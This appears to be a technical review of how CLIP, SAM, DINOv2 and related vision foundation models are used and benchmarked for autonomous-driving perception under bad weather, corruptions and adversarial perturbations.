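# CLIP, SAM and similar vision models in autonomous-driving perception: stress tests, synthetic training data and adversarial robustness

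## CLIP, SAM and how driving perception is measured

Vision foundation models are large image models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The two best known are CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a sentence, and SAM, the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in an image. Neither was designed for driving, but autonomous-driving researchers adopted them because cars encounter conditions that driving datasets cover poorly, such as snow, fog, unlit roads or a child partly hidden by a van. A model pretrained on millions of varied images may handle such scenes better than one trained only on clear-weather footage.

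Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. It has to produce several outputs at once from camera images. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. 3D object detection places a box around each road user and estimates its position and size in metres, its heading and usually its speed. Lane detection traces the lane boundaries, and traffic-sign recognition finds and classifies signs.

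Engineers have traditionally trained a separate network for each task on hand-labelled images. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), these networks do well in controlled settings but get worse on rare events, or when the weather, sensors or location change. More images of the missing conditions would help, but labelling them is slow. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues spent an average of more than an hour and a half labelling and checking each finely annotated street image, and they deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool did collect images in fog, night, rain and snow for *ACDC* (2021), and these took an average of 3.3 hours each to label and check.

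Annotators spent the extra time on pixels that nobody can identify from the image alone. Sakaridis and his co-authors drove each route again in clear daylight and matched the two recordings by GPS. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise beyond doubt in the bad-weather frame, then used the clear frame and the surrounding video to fill in or correct the rest. Occluded objects are similarly hard to label because an annotator has to decide how far an object extends behind whatever hides it.

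### CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. A linear projection gives both vectors the same number of dimensions, and normalisation scales each to unit length, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1.

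Training takes a batch of N matching pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. That gives N × N numbers, of which N belong to true pairs. Writing u for image vectors, v for text vectors and s for a scale factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

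The left-hand fraction is the probability of the right text for image i among all N texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for text i among all N images. Lowering the loss makes matching pairs more similar relative to mismatched ones. Radford et al. used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. They first tried a model that predicted the caption word by word, but dropped it because it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur. The matching objective was about four times more efficient than the simpler model.

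The scale s is a learned parameter. It started at about 14, and the developers capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

After training, CLIP can classify images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and a softmax converts the scaled similarities between the image and each sentence into probabilities. Suppose a road image has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a wet road" and 0.24 with "a photo of a dry road". At a scale of 100 these become 28 and 24, a difference of 4, so the probability of "wet" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 98%. At a scale of 14, where training starts, it would be only 64%.

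The probabilities depend only on the gap between the similarities. Values of 0.18 and 0.14 would also give 98% and 2%, and so might a photograph with no road in it, because the probabilities always sum to one over the given sentences. The 98% therefore shows which of the two sentences fits better, but it is a poor measure of how well either fits. The gap is also only 0.04, so lowering the higher similarity by that much would give an even split.

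The wording of the prompt also affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand everyday categories, putting "A photo of a" before the class name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. On driving tasks, however, zero-shot CLIP fell well behind a simple classifier on ResNet-50 features, both at recognising German traffic signs and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Radford and colleagues remark that people with no special training read traffic signs reliably.

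### SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3

CLIP gives one vector for a whole picture, whereas SAM works at the level of pixels. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues built SAM at Meta from three parts, described in *Segment Anything* (2023). A heavy image encoder runs once per picture and produces a map of features. A prompt encoder turns the user's prompt, such as a point, a box or a rough mask marking an object, into vectors. A light decoder combines the two and outputs a mask in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so a user can quickly try many prompts on one picture.

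A single point is often ambiguous. A click on a car door might mean the door, its window or the whole car, and a network that must output a single mask tends to average them. SAM therefore returns three masks, each with an estimate of its quality, and during training only the best mask contributes to the loss.

SAM helped produce its own training data. Professional annotators first marked objects by clicking on them with SAM's help, then added only the objects SAM had missed. In the last stage, the developers prompted SAM with a 32 × 32 grid of points on each image and kept the confident, stable masks. That stage produced all 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images in the published dataset, SA-1B. The developers suggested that annotators label things they could name, but did not collect the names. SAM therefore returns outlines without classes. It can separate a bus from the road, but another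 component has to identify it as a bus.

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended SAM to video. The model processes frames one at a time as they arrive. After each frame, a memory encoder compresses the predicted mask and the frame's features into a memory. A memory bank keeps the most recent memories and those from frames the user prompted. The next frame's features pass through an attention step over this bank before the decoder predicts the new mask. The original SAM's design assumed that a prompt always points at something. To handle occlusion, such as when a cyclist passes behind a lorry and reappears, SAM 2 has an extra output that predicts whether the object is present in the current frame.

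*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompt to a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or an example box, and the output to every matching object in the picture. A detector finds the objects and a tracker in the style of SAM 2 follows them through video. The detector estimates a global probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image, and scores how well each candidate region matches the phrase, assuming the phrase does apply to something in the image. Each candidate's final score is its match score multiplied by the global probability, so a low global probability suppresses every candidate. Training also included "hard negatives", plausible phrases for things that are absent, which improved recognition much more than splitting the score did.

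SAM 3 supplies the class names that SAM lacked, if someone lists the phrases to look for. Using only text prompts, it scored 65.2 on the Cityscapes validation images, on a 100-point scale defined below. The strongest earlier specialist model in the comparison scored 44.2. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200 data-centre GPU when given one phrase at a time. Meta's later release, *SAM 3.1*, runs about seven times faster when tracking 128 objects because it shares memory among them.

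### DINO features and diffusion models

DINO models learn from images alone. Each network learns to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found in *DINOv2* that, with enough curated images, this self-supervised method produces features that other tasks can use without retraining the network. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method to seven billion parameters and added Gram anchoring, a training step that stops the features of individual image patches from deteriorating during long runs.

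Diffusion models generate images. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a real image over many small steps, and the model learns to reverse it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Text can guide every step, as in Stable Diffusion, and so can a layout that specifies where road, cars and buildings should appear. The layout can also serve as labels for the finished image, but the labels are accurate only where the model followed the layout. Starting from a real photograph instead of noise lets the model edit it, for example by turning a sunny street into a snowy one.

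### Datasets and scores

The usual score for semantic segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class it is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly given that class, FP the false alarms and FN the misses, all counted over the whole test set. If a network labels 900 person pixels correctly, misses 100 and wrongly adds 200, the IoU for "person" is 900 / 1,200, or 75 on the 0-to-100 scale used here. The mean over classes is mIoU, in which a class that covers few pixels, such as bicycle, counts as much as road. Within a class, however, large nearby objects dominate, so a network can miss several distant pedestrians with little effect on the score. To correct for this, Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that gives more weight to pixels of small objects, multiplying each pixel's contribution by the average object size for the class divided by the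 size of the object it belongs to. Most papers still report plain mIoU.

The Cityscapes dataset has 5,000 finely labelled images from 27 cities and 20,000 coarsely labelled ones from 23 more, with 19 classes that count towards the score. Always predicting the most common class at each pixel position scores about 10 out of 100. ACDC has 4,006 images from Switzerland, split almost evenly among fog, night, rain and snow. It uses the same 19 classes, so a network trained on Cityscapes can be tested on it without retraining.

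The results of that test explain much of the interest in foundation models. HRNet, a strong segmentation network of its time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes after training on it, but the same model scored 35.3 on ACDC and 20.6 on ACDC's night images. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on ACDC's own labelled images, it reached 75.0 on ACDC. Trained on both datasets, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so the network had the capacity for both but had lacked the training data. Clear-weather accuracy also predicted robustness poorly. On ACDC, the older DeepLabv2 trailed HRNet by almost 20 points when both had trained on ACDC, but beat it by 38.0 to 35.3 when both had trained only on Cityscapes.

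BDD100K has 10,000 images with pixel-level segmentation labels. Sakaridis and colleagues checked them by hand and found only 1,346 taken in fog, rain, snow or at night. The labels on these had serious errors because the annotators had treated them like any other images. About 40% of the images in BDD100K's separate object-detection set were taken at night. Mapillary Vistas aims for diverse street scenes, but they are also mostly in daylight and clear weather. GTA5 consists of frames from a video game, which generates the labels automatically. A common experiment trains a model on GTA5 and tests it on Cityscapes. This measures how well the model transfers from rendered to photographed streets, and an improvement does not necessarily mean better performance in fog.

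The standard dataset for 3D detection is nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, captured with six cameras that together cover 360 degrees, a laser scanner (LiDAR) and five radars. People labelled two frames per second. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes, each object also has a visibility level, which records how much of it the cameras can see, so researchers can score occluded objects separately. The validation set has 6,019 labelled frames and roughly 122,000 objects.

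A detection counts as correct when its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre on the ground plane and the class agrees. Evaluators go down the list of detections from most to least confident, recording precision (the share so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The nuScenes protocol computes it at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres for each of ten classes, and mAP is the mean of all these values. *nuScenes* (2019) uses distance where other benchmarks use box overlap because pedestrians and bicycles are so narrow that a small error in position leaves no overlap.

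mAP takes no account of whether a box has the right size or speed. The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds that:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

The five errors e are in location, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing). For a detector with an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2, the five terms are 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0 and 0.8, which sum to 2.4. Adding 5 × 0.40 and dividing by ten gives an NDS of 0.44. Any error above 1 counts as 1, so a detector with a velocity error of 1.2 gets the same NDS as one with a much larger velocity error, if their other results are equal.

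### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is an image degradation that isn't designed to fool the model, such as blur, sensor noise, fog or snow. Benchmarks apply a fixed list of corruptions and report their average effect on the model's performance. In one such test on ImageNet photographs, Siméoni and colleagues measured error scores of 19.6 for DINOv3, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a Google successor to CLIP (lower is better).

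An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes in order to make a model fail. For an image x with correct answer y, a model f and its loss L, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

The condition under the maximum keeps the change small. The norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and it cannot exceed the perturbation budget ε. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar constraint to keep its changes to video frames imperceptible.

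Perturbation budgets are usually written as fractions of 255, because a standard image stores red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey pixel at 128, 128, 128 can therefore end up anywhere from 120 to 136 in each colour, which is hard to notice. But a frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million such values, and the attacker shifts each one in the direction that most increases the model's error, while random noise of the same size is uncoordinated. Good scores under corruption therefore give little assurance about adversarial perturbations, because corruption tests measure average performance rather than the worst case.

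### Backbone, image tool and object of attack

In driving research, these models serve most often as a backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Engineers keep the pretrained weights fixed or adjust them slightly, then train a smaller part on top for segmentation or detection. The choice of pretraining matters a lot. When Siméoni and colleagues froze several models and trained a single linear layer on Cityscapes labels, DINOv3 reached an mIoU of 81.1 and DINOv2 75.6, while SigLIP 2 and PEcore, both pretrained on image–text pairs, reached 64.8 and 61.1. The gap may arise because captions describe a whole image and rarely specify where things are.

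SAM can also outline the region of an image that a diffusion model should regenerate, and CLIP can check whether the result resembles "a street in heavy snow" or flag unusual camera frames.

CLIP and SAM are also targets for attack. OpenAI and Meta published the models' weights, so anyone can compute a perturbation against an exact copy, which is called a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, a perturbation computed on one model is used against another, and a driving network built on public weights is an obvious target.

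## Pretrained backbones in bad weather, at night and in new cities

To test domain generalisation, researchers train a segmentation network on one labelled dataset and score it on real datasets it was not trained on. The usual training set is GTA5, with 24,966 labelled rendered frames, and the usual test sets are the validation images of Cityscapes (500), BDD100K (1,000) and Mapillary Vistas (2,000). Papers report the average of the three mIoU scores. In a second version, researchers train on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and test on ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary. This tests the effects of snow, darkness and unfamiliar streets more directly because it involves no rendered images.

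*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) gathers published results for more than 40 methods. After training on GTA5, GTR, a 2021 method that gives the training images the styles of paintings, averages 40.8, and Rein, which adapts a DINOv2 backbone, averages 64.3. GTR is a weak example of the older work, though. Methods with a ResNet-101 backbone pretrained on ImageNet range from 35.1 to 48.0, and those with MiT-B5, a transformer about twice as large, range from 50.2 to 59.7. The best MiT-B5 method also used a diffusion model to make its training images look like photographs, so it too relied partly on a foundation model.

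### Network size and pretraining

The newer methods use vision transformers with 300 million parameters or more, compared with 43 million for ResNet-101, and they replace ImageNet with much broader pretraining. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that update them.

*Strong but simple* (Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues, 2023) came closest to separating the effect of model size from that of pretraining. It trained ViT-L, a transformer of about 300 million parameters, on GTA5 with the same decoder but different starting weights. Weights from ImageNet-21k, an enlarged version of ImageNet, gave an average of 48.6, and weights from EVA-02-CLIP, a successor to CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, gave 63.2. The much smaller SegFormer, which uses MiT-B5, scored 47.4 in the same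 paper, so nearly quadrupling the size of the network added only about one point until the pretraining changed as well.

EVA-02-CLIP and the other ViT-L were trained on different data and have slightly different architectures. EVA-02-CLIP's training also started from a model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Hümmer and colleagues credit all three differences but did not test them separately.

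Larger networks do better when the pretraining is broad. The small, base and large versions of EVA-02-CLIP averaged 46.6, 52.3 and 63.1 over four test sets, this time including ACDC. Small networks benefit from broad pretraining too. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 51.8 for the smallest DINOv2 trained on GTA5, against 38.9 for ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters. The gains from size shrink above 300 million parameters. In *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the six-billion-parameter image encoder of InternVL-C, a vision-language model, averaged 66.8, while a DINOv2 backbone a twentieth of its size averaged 67.5 under the same method. Most of the gap between the older methods and Rein thus comes from pretraining, and extra parameters help mainly by letting a network use that pretraining.

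### Rein

Rein, a method from a 2023 paper by Wei, Chen and colleagues, addresses a problem with fine-tuning. When they trained every weight of a pretrained backbone on images from the video game GTA5, the training loss fell further than with any alternative, but scores on real streets did not rise to match. The network had overfitted to the game and lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Freezing the backbone prevents this, but then only the decoder can adapt to the task. Rein keeps the backbone frozen and adds a small trainable correction after each layer.

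Let f<sub>i</sub> be the output of layer i, a matrix with one row per image patch and c features in each row. For that layer Rein stores 100 trainable vectors, or tokens, as the rows of a matrix T<sub>i</sub>. It first compares every patch with every token:

$$S_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i T_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

Each row of S<sub>i</sub> holds 100 weights that sum to one, and a large weight means that the patch closely matches that token. Rein then computes the correction and passes the corrected features to the next frozen layer, L<sub>i+1</sub>:

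$$\Delta f_i = \bigl(S_i'\,(T_i' W_T + b_T) + f_i\bigr) W_f + b_f, \qquad f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i)$$

The matrices W and offsets b are trainable, and all layers share them. Patches of a bicycle and patches of the pavement behind it match different tokens, so they receive different corrections. The primes mean that Rein drops the first token at this step. If a patch puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 and contribute little, so the network can limit changes to patches whose features are already good.

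Rein also saves parameters by storing each layer's tokens as the product of two smaller matrices. In ViT-L, which has 24 layers and 1,024 features per patch, 100 tokens would take 102,400 numbers per layer. The two matrices, 100 × 16 and 16 × 1,024, take 17,984. Together with the sharing between layers, this cuts the trainable parameters from 59 million to 3 million, about 1% of the backbone's size. The Mask2Former decoder adds another 20.6 million trainable parameters. Rein computes a set of query vectors from its tokens, and the decoder uses them to predict masks and a class for each mask.

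Training takes less than 12 hours on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card. A car could also keep one backbone and swap in 0.09 GB of Rein and decoder weights for a different task. But it would still have to run the whole backbone on every frame, and Hümmer and colleagues say their own model, which is about the same size, is not directly suitable for real-time use.

### CLIP, SAM, EVA02 and DINOv2 compared

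In the 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues trained five backbones on GTA5 in three ways: with the backbone frozen, with every weight trainable, and with Rein. Of the five, MAE was pretrained by reconstructing hidden patches of images, and EVA02 combines that kind of training with CLIP's image features. The scores below are averages over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary.

| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Rein |
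|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (Large) | 43.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| CLIP (Large) | 52.4 | 51.1 | 57.4 |
| SAM (Huge) | 54.2 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| EVA02 (Large) | 56.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2 (Large) | 61.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

DINOv2 beats every ResNet and MiT-B5 method in Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey, even with its weights frozen. SAM does little better than CLIP, although SAM's encoder is twice as large. This may be because SAM was not trained on class names.

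Hümmer and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their comparison because its developers used Cityscapes, one of the test sets, to choose pretraining images. This gives DINOv2 an advantage that CLIP lacks, but it probably doesn't explain DINOv2's whole lead. In the *Rein++* experiments, frozen DINOv2 beat frozen EVA02 by 5.9 points on Cityscapes and by 8.7 on BDD100K. Pretraining on images chosen to resemble Cityscapes could help on any street scene, though, so the size of the advantage remains unknown.

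Rein's average gain did not extend to pedestrians and riders, two classes that matter for driving. On Cityscapes, Rein with DINOv2 scored 73.9 for pedestrians and 43.3 for riders, while full fine-tuning scored 75.8 and 48.2. The pattern was the same with EVA02. Rein's gains came from classes such as sidewalk, which went from 44.5 to 59.1. The revised method in *Rein++* removed this weakness, scoring 81.1 for pedestrians and 52.5 for riders, against 79.5 and 50.3 for full fine-tuning.

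### Full fine-tuning and VLTSeg

Full fine-tuning does badly in the table partly because Wei and colleagues trained for so long. VLTSeg, the 2023 method from Hümmer and colleagues, trains all the weights of a CLIP-type backbone, with no added modules or special losses. Its backbone learning rate is a tenth of the decoder's, as in Rein's experiments. But Hümmer and colleagues stopped training on GTA5 after 5,000 steps of 16 images, which was early enough to avoid overfitting to the game. Wei and colleagues ran 40,000 steps of four images, twice as many images in total.

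On the same three test sets, CLIP scored 56.0 with VLTSeg and 51.1 when Wei and colleagues fully fine-tuned it. EVA-02-CLIP scored 63.2 with VLTSeg, and Wei and colleagues' fully fine-tuned EVA02 scored 60.9. Rein's lead over full fine-tuning was 6.3 points for CLIP and 2.7 for EVA02, but its lead over VLTSeg is only 1.4 and 0.4. The two teams' set-ups differed in other ways too, but much of Rein's benefit seems to be protection against overfitting, which a short training run also provides. Hümmer and colleagues found that freezing only the encoder's last layers lowered scores slightly, while freezing the early ones lowered them considerably.

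*Rein++* splits the comparison between patches and tokens into several parallel parts and adds a nonlinear step to the correction, without adding parameters. With DINOv2, it averaged 67.5 after training on GTA5, compared with 65.6 for the frozen backbone and 61.7 for full fine-tuning. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above because Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Cityscapes at a higher resolution.

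Adaptation mattered less when the models were trained on Cityscapes. Across ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary, DINOv2 averaged 70.1 with its weights frozen and 71.0 with the new method. For EVA02, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 69.0 to 67.5. Real street photographs may give a model less to overfit to than video game images do.

*Rein++* also covers domain adaptation, where engineers have images of the new conditions but no labels for them. This is an easier problem than domain generalisation. A teacher network, a slowly updated copy of the network in training, labels the new images. The network in training learns from labelled images, from new images with labelled objects pasted in, and from new images with random patches hidden, for which its output has to match the teacher's labels for the full image. SAM 2 outlines the objects in the new images, and a small module learns to assign a class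 to each outline, which sharpens the boundaries. For models trained on GTA5, adapting to unlabelled Cityscapes images raised the score on Cityscapes from 62.4 to 72.0 for CLIP and from 70.7 to 76.9 for DINOv2.

### Weather compared with new cities

Hümmer and colleagues also trained networks on each real dataset in turn and tested them on all the others. This shows how much performance drops when a network trains on Cityscapes instead of images from the test dataset.

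| Test set | SegFormer, trained on Cityscapes | SegFormer, trained on the same dataset | VLTSeg, trained on Cityscapes | VLTSeg, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 58.6 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Mapillary | 69.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 83.8 |
| BDD100K | 58.0 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

SegFormer lost 16.4 points on ACDC's bad weather and darkness, while VLTSeg lost 6.7. On Mapillary, SegFormer lost 9.8 points and VLTSeg 6.6. On BDD100K, better pretraining raised both scores by about eight points but left the loss almost unchanged, at 6.5 points compared with 6.4. Some of the remaining loss may come from BDD100K's faulty bad-weather labels, because a network trained on them can learn to reproduce the errors. A network that started from SAM's weights and trained on Cityscapes scored 60.5 on ACDC, so the weights gave little protection against bad weather.

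VLTSeg and Rein with DINOv2 have the best results on real bad weather, and both beat even the HRNet trained on ACDC's own labels. Rein with DINOv2, trained on Cityscapes, scored 77.6 on ACDC overall, with 79.5 in snow, 78.2 in rain, 76.4 in fog and 70.6 at night. VLTSeg scored 77.9 overall.

Wei and colleagues also trained Rein on Cityscapes and tested it on Cityscapes images with 16 corruptions at the highest severity. They compared it with HGFormer, a method that uses a 196-million-parameter transformer. Rein scored higher on snow (63.8 to 55.4), fog and every kind of blur. But with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value at random, Rein scored only 6.2 and HGFormer 27.2. With shot noise, the grain that cameras produce in poor light, Rein scored 13.1 and HGFormer 32.9. Despite these differences, their averages over all 16 corruptions were close, at 60.0 for Rein and 59.4 for HGFormer.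 ACDC's night photographs are presumably far less noisy than the noisy images in this test.

Object detection in bad weather improved less than segmentation did. Hümmer and colleagues trained detectors on clear daytime images and measured their average precision at 50% box overlap. The detector with EVA-02-CLIP weights scored 56.6 on clear days, 44.4 on clear nights, 41.8 in fog and 26.6 on rainy nights. It lost more than half of its clear-day score on rainy nights, but still beat the best ImageNet-pretrained method, which scored 19.2 there.

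### CLIP inside a 3D detector

In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) put CLIP into BEVDet, a 3D detector. BEVDet estimates the depth of each pixel and uses it to place image features on a map seen from above. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, covers detectors that combine the views of all the car's cameras into one such map. It applies eight corruptions, each at three severities, to the nuScenes validation images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, a reduced number of colours, dead cameras and lost frames.

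The main measure is the mean resilience rate, the share of its clean NDS that a detector keeps under corruption:

$$\text{mRR} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here i is the corruption type and l is its severity. The ordinary BEVDet scored 0.3500 on clean images. Its scores under the eight corruptions ranged from 0.0969 in snow to 0.2599 in excessive brightness, with a mean of 0.2049. The resilience rate is therefore 0.2049 / 0.3500, or 58.5%.

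Xie and colleagues then replaced the backbone with CLIP and trained the detector in three ways. They kept CLIP frozen, fine-tuned everything at once, or trained the detection head first with CLIP frozen and then fine-tuned everything. They repeated each run with corruption augmentation, which adds corrupted copies of images to the training data.

| Backbone | Clean NDS | Mean corrupted NDS | mRR | Clean NDS, augmented | Mean corrupted NDS, augmented | mRR, augmented |
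|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.350 | 0.205 | 58.5% | 0.333 | 0.273 | 82.1% |
| CLIP, frozen | 0.222 | 0.117 | 52.6% | 0.209 | 0.150 | 71.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned at once | 0.361 | 0.213 | 59.1% | 0.343 | 0.278 | 80.8% |
| CLIP, head first | 0.371 | 0.227 | 61.2% | 0.367 | 0.309 | 84.3% |

Frozen CLIP did badly even on clean images, probably because its training captions rarely specify distances. Training the detection head first helped because a new head starts with random weights, and its early errors can damage good features in the backbone.

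Augmentation helped much more than CLIP. It added 0.068 to the baseline's mean corrupted NDS, while CLIP with head-first training added 0.022 without augmentation and 0.036 with it. But the augmented detectors had trained on the same corruptions they were tested on, which Xie and colleagues warn defeats the benchmark's purpose of comparing models. Augmentation did also bring a gain in a separate test on real night images. It does not replace missing information, however. The baseline's score in snow rose from 0.097 to 0.266, but its score with dead cameras went from 0.231 to 0.227.

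The resilience rate, the share of its clean score that a detector keeps on corrupted images, can mislead when clean scores differ. Frozen CLIP with augmentation has a rate of 71.7%, compared with 58.5% for the plain baseline, but it scores lower on corrupted images (0.150 against 0.205) because its clean score is lower.

The detector's design may matter more than CLIP or augmentation. DETR3D, which does not estimate depth for each pixel, used neither and kept 70.8% of its clean NDS of 0.422. The comparison isn't controlled, because DETR3D also took larger images than the BEVDet models in the main benchmark. But among the 30 camera-only detectors Xie and colleagues tested, those relying on depth estimates lost the most. Depth errors were largest in snow and darkness.

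### Weather descriptions and colour augmentation

CLIP can also provide information about the weather. For *WeatherProof*, Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 174,000 images in pairs that show the same scene in clear and in bad weather. The two images in a pair share the same labels, so nearly all of the difference between a model's scores on them comes from the weather. Combinations such as rain with fog usually lower a segmentation network's scores more than rain or snow alone.

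The method gives the segmentation network a description of the weather. CLIP encodes the image and 20 short texts about weather effects and their severity. A small trainable network uses the image vector to assign a weight to each text. The method joins the weighted sum of the text vectors to the image vector and feeds both into the segmentation network through attention layers. This raised mIoU by up to 10.2% on the paired dataset and up to 8.4% on ACDC, relative to the same networks without the descriptions.

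The networks in these tests had ImageNet-pretrained backbones, so the gains may be smaller with DINOv2 or EVA02. The paired dataset has ten classes, including road, building, tree and sky, but no vehicles or people. The method describes the weather of the whole image in one vector. This can help a network interpret a blurred kerb, but the vector contains no information about a kerb hidden under snow, and more training would not change that.

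Colour augmentation, an old remedy for changes in lighting, may not help a backbone pretrained on billions of images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, found no benefit on GOOSE, a set of off-road images from four robot platforms. Removing random changes of brightness and colour from the training of a DINOv3 backbone raised the score slightly, from 74.68 to 74.83, and correcting colour differences between the cameras lowered it by 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backbone had already seen enough variation in exposure and white balance during pretraining. However, they trained and tested on images from the same benchmark, so the result may not hold for conditions absent from the training data.

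The GOOSE results also support the earlier point about pretraining. Six backbones of about 300 million parameters scored between 63.6 and 68.3, depending only on their pretraining. A three-billion-parameter network pretrained on ImageNet scored 66.1, while an 840-million-parameter DINOv3 scored 74.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters more than the decoder. That seems too strong, because replacing Mask2Former with a simpler decoder lowered the score by 4.7 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst of the six similar-sized backbones.

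Augmentation has had mixed effects in tests on unfamiliar data. In the GTA5 experiments of Hümmer and colleagues, RandAugment, a set of random colour changes, raised the ImageNet-21k backbone's score by 3.0 points but lowered the EVA-02-CLIP backbone's by 0.7. In object detection it helped both, adding 2.7 points for EVA-02-CLIP and 0.9 for ImageNet-21k.

Saito and Hotta (2025) improved on Rein with a data augmentation in *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*. They used a Fourier transform to separate gradual changes across an image, such as shading and colour cast, from fine detail such as edges. To find which part identifies a dataset, they took 300 images each from GTA5 and ImageNet and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space came from the other dataset. Removing more of the gradual changes made the two sets harder to tell apart,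 up to a point. Their augmentation therefore weakens the gradual part of each training image by a random amount, equally in red, green and blue so that grass and pavement keep distinguishable colours. With it, Rein gained 1.4 points on average when trained on GTA5, and 3.3 points on ACDC's night images when trained on Cityscapes, so even strong pretraining had left room for improvement at night.

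## Simulating weather, lighting, sensor faults and occlusion in road images

A clear-day photograph altered to show snow or darkness can keep its existing labels, which avoids the slow labelling that real bad-weather images need. But the alteration has to leave every road user, kerb and lane marking where it was, or the labels become wrong.

### Rule-based corruptions

The simplest methods alter images with fixed formulas. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 of these formulas to street images, taking the set from an earlier image-classification benchmark. The set has three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has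 five levels of severity. Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, had an average precision of 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and a mean of 12.2 across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Michaelis and colleagues asked developers to use the set only for testing, not for training.

These scores are useful only if they predict performance in real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests this for segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The paper scores each network on the real images in ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3. Across networks, the average corruption score had a correlation of 0.759 with the ACDC score. The correlation between simulated and real conditions was high for snow (0.867) but low for fog (0.349). Squaring these correlations shows that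 the simulation accounts for 75% of the variance between networks in real snow and 12% in real fog.

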